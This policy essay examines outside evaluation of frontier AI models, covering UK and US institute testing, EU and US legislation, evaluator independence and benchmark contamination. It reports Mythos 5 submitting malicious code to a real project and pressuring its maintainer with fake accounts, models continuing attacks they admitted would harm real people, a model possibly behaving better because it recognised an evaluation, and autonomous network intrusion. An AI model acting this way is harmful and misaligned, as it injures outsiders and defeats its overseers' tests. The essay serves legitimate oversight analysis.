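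The centre has also renegotiated its older agreements with the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Its new director, Chris Fall, said in the same announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential (MeriTalk). Following political directives is compatible with independent measurement if politicians choose the subjects and scientists decide what the results mean. But the November reports that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office make that division less certain.

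The centre also has a limited part in the administration's decisions, because under the June executive order the National Security Agency chooses which models are covered. The centre does not have to tell the public about its tests, so outsiders can learn little from the figure of 40 assessments. The British institute is easier to judge because it publishes far more detail about at least some of its work.

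### The Zero Energy test

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into. In the British institute's earlier ranges, its experts planted a sequence of weaknesses, each leading to the next. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of these ranges, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. Completing such a range shows that a model can find a way in when experts have planted one.

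The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and deliberately planted no route through the network. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

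| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). No human helped the models. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's head, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

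The older model's failures show that Zero Energy was not easy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, but by the rule of thumb applied earlier to the FBI's volunteers, it could still fail as often as one time in four.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public product. Testing without them is still useful, because an attacker might find a way round the safeguards or steal the model. The result is also less certain because no security team was watching the network and a mistake in the set-up gave the model extra access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. That access matters because the range was meant to test whether a model could find its own way through a well-protected network.

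The lack of defenders may matter more. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra could spend 40 hours inside a network without anyone looking for it. A real company might have noticed the intruder in that time, though many companies are less well protected than Zero Energy. The private evaluator Irregular also tested the model and found large improvements in some skills, but almost none in evading detection. It averaged 52 per cent on those tasks, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

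The test bears on OpenAI's own rating of its models. The company calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model meets either of two conditions, as OpenAI defines them:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, real and critical systems.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

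OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at its launch in November, and the institute said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. The results fit the second condition fairly well, but they come from one simulated network and provide no direct evidence about the real systems in the first condition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is less alarming, reporting that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may have meant different things by a hardened target, or the head start and the absence of defenders may explain the different results. A run of Zero Energy with the mistake corrected and a security team on duty would help to settle this.

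The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before the launch. Twelve runs would not have fitted into four days one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. Four days were enough because the model succeeded. If it had failed, readers could not have known whether it lacked the ability or the time, because GPT-6 Astra often needed nearly two days for a single run.

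The institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI could have learned of them earlier, but outside experts could not examine them before the company decided to release the model. Wright's rule for police weapons would have required that examination to come first. Publishing sooner would not have embarrassed OpenAI much, since the institute agreed with the company's assessment. The institute was in a more awkward position with its July test of an Anthropic model.

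### The July 2026 incident

In that test, the institute asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and used fake accounts it had created to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

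The institute found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals had prevented it.

Much of what the public knows about the AI Security Institute's mistakes comes from its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, a week after the discovery. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access to download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It had accepted this risk with earlier, less capable models and admitted that it did not reconsider quickly enough. In some runs it had also worded the task wrongly, so that the task seemed impossible without going beyond the instructions. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where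 it had everything it needed to complete the task.

The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody noticed until 28 July, when a general security system flagged data leaving the institute through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. The institute described the event as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". The test was less controlled than that suggests, since the institute had no system for watching it as it ran and the model was contacting strangers on the open internet.

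The institute also stressed that the public could not obtain the models in the form it had tested. That is true, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers without the safety filters built into Fable 5. For those customers, the test may have been closer to normal use than the institute's assurance suggests.

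### Who was to blame?

The institute and Anthropic each had an interest in how the model's behaviour was explained. If the test had misled Mythos 5, the institute was mainly at fault, but if the model had attacked people it could tell were real, that would reflect badly on Anthropic. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the model "had been deliberately given internet access". During the test, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", which fitted the view that it had mistaken them for part of the exercise.

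To examine this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident at the institute without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers stopped the replay just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

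After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. When the researchers let it continue instead, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against a simple misunderstanding. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked information about the maintainer, the additions should have made attacks less frequent. The researchers instead proposed "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model used poor arguments that let it continue the task. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

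The experiment was not neutral, because the institute was investigating an accident it had helped to cause. But the experiment did not single out Anthropic's model. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked even though they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its results.

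The two organisations published their analyses on the same day, 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gave the same count of nine runs out of 43 and acknowledged that the actions had affected real people and organisations. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

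Anthropic's newer models attacked less often, but the institute suspected that one of them, Opus 5.5, improved partly because it detected that it might be under evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic over whether this or better training explained the improvement. A developer would naturally prefer to credit better training, so it is useful that the institute published its doubts.

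A few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive material removed. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. METR is not part of the dispute, but it has a conflict of interest too, since it publicly lists the institute as a financial supporter.

### Independence from developers and from ministers

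The AI Security Institute's record on openness is much better than the FBI's on pepper spray, where the tester was also a public official. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) names the company whose model behaved worst. The institute separately disclosed a flaw in its own cloud system that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. It had found and fixed the flaw itself, so an organisation that mainly wanted to protect its reputation would have had little reason to publish this.

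Still, the institute needs the developers' goodwill. A company that disliked its findings could stop supplying models before release, and the institute could then test them only after release. Neither company involved in the July incident has done this. Anthropic worked closely with the institute on the investigation. Three months after the institute reported the misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. This cooperation suggests that the institute can criticise developers without losing access, but it is still possible that the institute has softened or withheld other findings to keep that access.

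Developers may also gain more say over how outsiders test their models. On 29 July, the day after the institute discovered its incident, OpenAI models attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, which had given them internet access by mistake. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later said it would examine outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. This is a sensible precaution, but an evaluator who needs the developer's approval for a test's conditions has less control over what it tests.

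The institute still defends switching off safeguards, but in response to the accident it is limiting what models can reach on the internet, introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checking that models can solve each task in the intended way. It has also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour.

Pressure could also come from the government, because the department that runs the institute wants Britain to profit from AI. When the minister Feryal Clark answered the question about statutory powers, she began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and describing the government's efforts to secure its economic benefits. In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked how the government could delay a model that the institute thought might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. He also began with optimism about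 what AI would do for British people (Parallel Parliament). Neither answer shows that the government interfered with a test. But the National Institute of Justice, which had a similar mixture of duties, summarised some of its pepper-spray research too favourably.

People who move between government and the AI industry can create a subtler conflict, because an official may hope for a job at a company whose products the government is testing. The chair of the House of Commons science committee raised a related concern in a letter, that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role. The letter also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. Clifford's case concerns a senior adviser and is not evidence that the institute's testers have favoured a future employer.

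Members of Parliament could watch for such pressures, but they have had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. The Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked for one in July 2026. On 7 September the committee wrote to de Zoete asking for it to be arranged urgently, and complained that nobody had confirmed the meeting until that week.

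## Laws and proposals that would require outside evaluation of AI models

As of December 2026, no statute in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an AI model. The European Union comes closest to requiring outside testing, through a voluntary code of practice. California requires developers to publish their own risk assessments, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027.

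| Question | EU, for developers that follow the code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an outsider test the model? | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No |
| Who chooses and pays the tester? | The developer chooses; the code has no rule on fees | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one |
| Must anyone disclose the tester's conflicts of interest? | Not expressly | No | No |
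| Must the developer publish results? | A summary, in some cases | Yes, of its own assessment | It must publish its risk-management documents |
| Can anyone refuse the release? | No, but the European Commission can order a recall | No | No |

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are models about as capable as the most advanced ones, whose effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread across the European market. Article 55 of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, requires developers to evaluate these models using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The clause on evaluation does not mention outside testers.

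The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The delay does not apply to Article 55.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to comply with Article 55. The European Commission had appointed them as independent experts, and they expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Developers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that ignores the Code could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

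### When the Code calls for outsiders

A developer that follows the Code must assess a model fully before putting it on the market. The assessment must always cover four risks: loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, manipulation of large numbers of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer's own staff must test the model for each risk, and so must qualified outside evaluators unless one of the two exceptions applies.

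A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is about as safe as an older one, or safer. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of nothing else that suggests a materially greater risk. A company launching its strongest model yet could rarely use this exception. But the older model can be one that was on sale before the Code came out in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it. The developer only has to know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

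The developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and could not appoint any. The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. It would have to justify the missing test to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but it would decide for itself how much extra uncertainty to allow for.

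### Who counts as qualified and independent

Evaluators qualify if they know the particular danger well, have tested models before, keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The Code's suggested signs of expertise are a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field or having developed a widely used testing method. The chemist in the classroom-fog example knew little about lungs, so he or she would not have qualified to test for asthma risk. The theft of METR's key shows why evaluators must also keep information secure.

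To be independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its associated companies, and the developer must not control the evaluator's conclusions. The evaluator must also have contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy.

This definition does not forbid fees. An evaluator that charges many developers, as Apollo Research does, could probably meet it, while one with a single client could not. The Code sets no limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer, whereas the FDA's disclosure rule for drug trials has limits in dollars. The term "operational dependence" is also vague. Nobody can test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, so on a literal reading almost no outside evaluator would be independent, though the drafters presumably meant something narrower.

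The Code also has no cooling-off period, a minimum time before someone who worked for a developer may evaluate its models, though an evaluator's own policy might include one. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office, but only in terms of the qualification criteria, which cover expertise, security and confidentiality. The developer does not have to list the evaluator's financial ties.

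### Access before and after release

The Code is stricter about access. Where a test requires it, evaluators should be able to see the model's internal activity and chain of thought, and use the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have relevant information about its training and earlier test results, and enough computing time to repeat their runs. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. The British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, although OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer.

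The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Such a rule would have helped Epoch AI when it typed its held-back FrontierMath problems into ChatGPT, though a mathematics test falls outside the four risks.

After release, the developer also has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. It must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules on reporting weaknesses, and those rules may not let it delay publication for more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing the findings would materially increase the danger.

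If an evaluator reports a flaw to the developer two weeks after launch and the developer uses the full six weeks, the public would learn of the flaw eight weeks after launch. The model's successor could be on sale by then. GPT-6 Astra was solving the hardest FrontierMath problems by mid-September 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The six-week limit does not cover evaluators who test a model before release. The Code envisages that they keep control over publishing their findings, subject to any confidentiality duty they have accepted. Their right to publish is therefore weaker than that of the evaluators the limit covers, although their findings could still influence the launch.

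The Code can also put some pressure on companies that do not follow it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's provisions with the practices of eight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

### What the regulator and the public receive

The AI Office gets a report on each model, including every test result relevant to the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It can ask for more samples, whereas the FDA routinely receives the raw data from drug trials. The developer may redact its report to the AI Office only where national security law requires it.

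The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report has to justify the release and explain whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not include the evaluators' own reports. The AI Office might therefore not see those reports until three weeks after the launch. If a confidentiality agreement covers an evaluator's report, the AI Office might not get it at all, although the developer would still have to report the results.

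The public may get much less, because developers have to publish a summary only if, and as far as, it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for the summary and does not require developers to publish the evaluators' reports. Wright's rule for police weapons is far stricter, because it would have made the full research public before any decision.

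The developer itself decides whether to release a model. It writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, must explain them to the AI Office, and may release the model only if the model meets them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about a model and access to it, and to order a recall. A developer that expects the AI Office to read its test results has some reason to test properly. But a recall comes after people have started using the model, and it cannot retrieve copies they have downloaded.

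### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report for each model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the part played by outside evaluators, "if any". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the EU rules, under which disclosures go to regulators. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check its account of its tests.

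An earlier version of the bill required annual audits by third parties, according to a July 2025 analysis by a California State Assembly committee. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law leaves out the audit requirement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without strong outside verification, the authorities may enforce the law only in egregious cases. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites an expert report to California's governor. Drawing on the example of the tobacco industry, the experts considered transparency insufficient on its own because companies can mislead the public even when the evidence is available.

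The audits would have closed only part of this gap, because the auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, not whether the protocols were adequate. If a developer had promised to test for biological dangers with a short multiple-choice quiz, an auditor could truthfully have certified that it had followed its protocol.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows the Californian law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California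 Makeover* (2026).

From January, developers in New York will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*). Large developers have the heaviest duties and must also follow what they publish. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), but its power to write and enforce disclosure rules does not let it approve models.

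Illinois legislators went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, a bill that would require independent third-party audits. *A view from DC*, a column published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this requirement the main difference between the bill and the laws in California and New York. The legislature's vote alone did not make the bill law.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June, two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, included the same idea in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, although two Democrats besides Trahan supported it.

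In July the six supporters, three Republicans and three Democrats, introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the latest step recorded in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill's requirements increase with a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the framework would have to cover a company's internal use of its models as well as their release. It would also have to meet minimum requirements set under the bill, so a developer could not satisfy the auditor by promising very little.

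The largest developers would also undergo continuing assessment by licensed "independent verification organizations". These organisations would judge whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risk enough, according to a summary on the legislation tracker BillTrack50. For example, they could object to the multiple-choice quiz even if the developer had given it exactly as promised.

A verifier could not stop a release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government lacked such a clear legal power in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. But the condition is strict, because if a verifier concluded that a developer's tests were too weak to show whether a model was dangerous, the secretary would still lack evidence of imminent danger.

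The bill would also override state laws that set their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for AI developers, so companies would have one set of rules instead of several. But if Congress weakened the audit requirement before passing the bill, states could lose the power to impose a stronger one.

### Blocking a release, or licensing it

Senators have been negotiating a bill that would give the government a more direct power, to block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on the talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. Developers would also have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes.

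In September the negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They disagreed mainly over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles for a law, which also included federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

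A power to block a release is weaker than a licensing system like the one for drugs. If the regulator is short of staff and does nothing, an unreviewed drug stays off the market, but an unreviewed model would go on sale under a blocking rule. The bill that was before Congress in December is closer to the drug system because it would require approval before release.

Licensing also makes the regulator's delays more harmful to developers and to people who would benefit from the model. A power to block releases avoids that harm for models that nobody objects to, but the government then has to find the danger in time and be ready to defend its decision in court.

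Under the June executive order, by contrast, the government's access to a model before release is voluntary and subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property requirements.

### Who would pay the verifiers?

Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, says the act would create a "competitive marketplace" of independent verifiers. It believes AI systems are advancing faster than people's ability to keep them in check. Competition could produce better tests and more evaluators than a single government office.

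It could also reward leniency if developers choose and pay their verifiers. A very large developer could leave a strict verifier for another when its contract ended, as a manufacturer can change laboratories. Verifiers would also have few customers, and one that earned its income equally from five developers would lose a fifth of it if one left.

Licensing is the bill's main protection against verifiers that approve weak frameworks to please their clients. A verifier that did this would risk its licence and all its income, not only a fifth. This works only if the licensing office examines verdicts and is willing to withdraw licences. The office would need its own experts, and the companies it regulated would be among the most likely to offer them better-paid jobs.

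Large companies can also benefit from regulation that smaller rivals cannot afford. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by placing duties only on large developers, and officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The Code offers smaller companies help from the AI Office and lets them submit shorter reports. But the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future also pose a catastrophic risk.

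### Delay and the shortage of evaluators

California legislators would have waited until 2030 to require auditors, and the Code excuses developers that cannot find any. The European technology-policy think tank interface argued that a firm requirement would increase the supply of evaluators, because new ones could enter the market knowing that developers would need them. It recommended requiring outside tests unless a developer searched for four weeks and found no evaluator. The Code also gives four weeks as an example of a search period, but it exempts models similar to older ones as well.

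A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is manageable. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year that need outside tests for all four of the Code's risks, and that three people spend four weeks on each test:

10 × 3 × 4 = 120 tests a year

120 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 weeks of work

That is a year's work for 30 people, if each works 48 weeks. METR alone had about 35 employees in September 2026. METR's more thorough assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks instead of 12. At that rate, the same number of studies would take nearly 70 people.

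Evaluation also requires the right mix of specialists, because an expert on computer intrusion cannot stand in for a virologist. Several developers may need the same specialists at once if they launch models in the same month. But a few hundred qualified people would probably be enough to meet the Code's requirements, even allowing for a good deal of spare capacity.

The delay may also be shorter than it looks, because outside evaluators can work while the developer's staff do their own tests. A four-week evaluation need not postpone a launch by four weeks, but it will if the developer finishes the model shortly before the launch, or if the evaluators find something that needs fixing before release, which is the purpose of the test.

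### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders the details of an unreleased model. The Code lets them require confidentiality, but each developer has to decide for itself whether an evaluator is good enough. Under interface's proposal, the AI Office would accredit evaluators after checking their competence, independence and integrity, so that companies could trust them with commercially sensitive information.

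Accreditation would probably make developers more willing to open their records, and would make it harder for them to pick a friendly but incompetent evaluator. It would not determine what the evaluator may tell the public. METR had exceptional access at Anthropic and still could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. A regulator with access to that evidence could check METR's conclusions, but readers would have to trust the regulator as well as the evaluator.

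## Where testing an AI model differs from testing a weapon or a drug

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | What the tester sees | Who can stop publication | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI pepper-spray tests, 1987–89 | The FBI; the seller later paid a company owned by an agent's wife | The FBI | The finished spray | The FBI | The FBI, for its own agents |
| British CS spray, 1995–96 | The government | The Home Office and Porton Down | The spray and its ingredients | The Home Office | The Home Office, though chief constables could decline |
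| American drug approval | The drug company | The company, under a plan it gives the FDA | The FDA sees the raw trial data and the factory | The company can keep a trial out of the journals, but not from the FDA | The FDA |
| FrontierMath, 2024–26 | OpenAI | Epoch AI | The model's answers | Nobody could stop the scores, but OpenAI controlled disclosure of its own role | No approval depends on the score |
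| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | METR | Company data, staff and scores of unreleased models | Anthropic can remove material | Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | The British government | The institute | Unreleased models with safeguards off | The government | The developer |

Who pays for testing doesn't reliably show how strict the review is. Drug companies pay for their own trials but face the strictest review of all, because the FDA sees the data and can refuse the drug. In the three AI cases, neither the evaluator nor a regulator backing it could refuse a release. Legislators could change that, but other differences come from the nature of AI models and would remain under any law.

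### Expertise inside the companies

A toxicologist who has never worked for a manufacturer can test pepper spray with methods that universities and public laboratories teach. Fewer people know how to test a frontier model well, and many of them work for a developer. Much of the skill is elicitation, which means finding the instructions, tools and supporting software that bring out a model's full ability. A tester who does this badly will underestimate what the model can do.

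*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were the developers' own and about 166 were by outsiders. The same outside groups recur from one developer to the next, and some take money from developers they help to evaluate. These figures don't show how many outsiders could do the testing, because a developer may prefer its own staff to capable outsiders.

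Outsiders also know more than developers about some dangers. Developers need virologists to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen, and governments hold classified knowledge about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can "supplement expertise" as well as add independence, though it describes using them only "where appropriate".

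Expert staff can overlook things too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. The company identified that set in August while assembling records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case itself, but it might not have done so then if it had not been preparing records for an outsider.

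Because skill is concentrated in the AI companies, it is harder to justify a rule that excludes commercial research, as Wright's rule would have done for the criteria used to judge police weapons. The case for outside review is no weaker, since the FDA's scientists check drug companies' work even though those companies know their products best.

It does give some independence rules greater drawbacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, take a cooling-off period. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which could gain from more auditing. A toxicologist would miss little during such a break, but an AI tester who sat out the second half of 2026 would have missed both Astra models and the jump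 in hacking ability that came with them. A short break combined with full disclosure would probably protect independence well enough without wasting scarce expertise.

### What each level of access can establish

A police force with doubts about a pepper spray can send a canister to a laboratory without asking the manufacturer. Anyone can also pay to test a released AI model, but by then the results can't affect the decision to release it. Nobody can buy an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or a model's training records.

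*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels of access to a model and treats information about the model separately.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Released product only | Question it as a customer would | Whether people can already get dangerous help from it |
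| Black-box, before release | Question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought or without its safeguards | Whether the evaluator's methods bring out a dangerous ability |
| Grey-box | See some of the model's internal values and train it further on chosen data | How likely a rare answer is, and whether more training uncovers a hidden ability |
| White-box | See and change all of its internal activity | Whether it has abilities or tendencies that its answers do not reveal |
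| Company information | Read about its training data, internal tests and safeguards | Whether the company's claims match its own evidence |

An evaluator with black-box access can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by finding it, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has none, because nobody can try every possible question.

Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If the answer has three words, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the probability of the whole answer is:

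0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

The tester can calculate this without waiting for the answer to appear. If a million people ask the question after release, about 100 of them will get that answer. The calculation is harder for real answers, because they are longer and the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways.

Evaluators also need time. The European Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious weaknesses, because there is no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version on sale differs from the one tested.

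Developers do take a risk by giving deeper access. An outsider may work out parts of a model's design from its probabilities, and someone with white-box access might even reconstruct some of the model itself. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk by having evaluators work on the company's premises, or through software that keeps the model on the company's servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a middle course in which evaluators work inside the company, on terms agreed in advance, with the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments. METR's six employees at Anthropic now have something close to this.

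Evaluators depend on the company for the records they see. The highest level of assurance in Brundage and colleagues' scheme would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but neither that level nor the one below it is feasible yet.

An AI developer's control over access to its model strengthens the case for independent testing but also makes it harder to achieve. The developer can get a reassuring report from an honest tester by giving them only a few days with the model or by leaving its filters on.

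### Published questions can spoil a test

Publishing the method of a pepper-spray test does not change the spray, but a published AI test can end up in the next model's training data, because developers train models on text and code from the internet.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task describes a problem in a real open-source program, and hidden tests check the model's fix. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

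To look for contamination, the company used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or wording from the task description. Google's model did this in one case when given only the task's ID number. The models' training data therefore included at least some of the tasks, but this does not show how much that raised their scores.

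Many tasks were also faulty. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 that its o3 model had often failed, and found serious problems in 82 (59.4 per cent). These make up 16 per cent of the whole set, so a model with no advance knowledge was unlikely to score above 84 per cent. The record at the time was 80.9 per cent. One task's hidden tests checked for a parameter that the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 identified the parameter anyway, and its chain of thought included information from the program's release notes.

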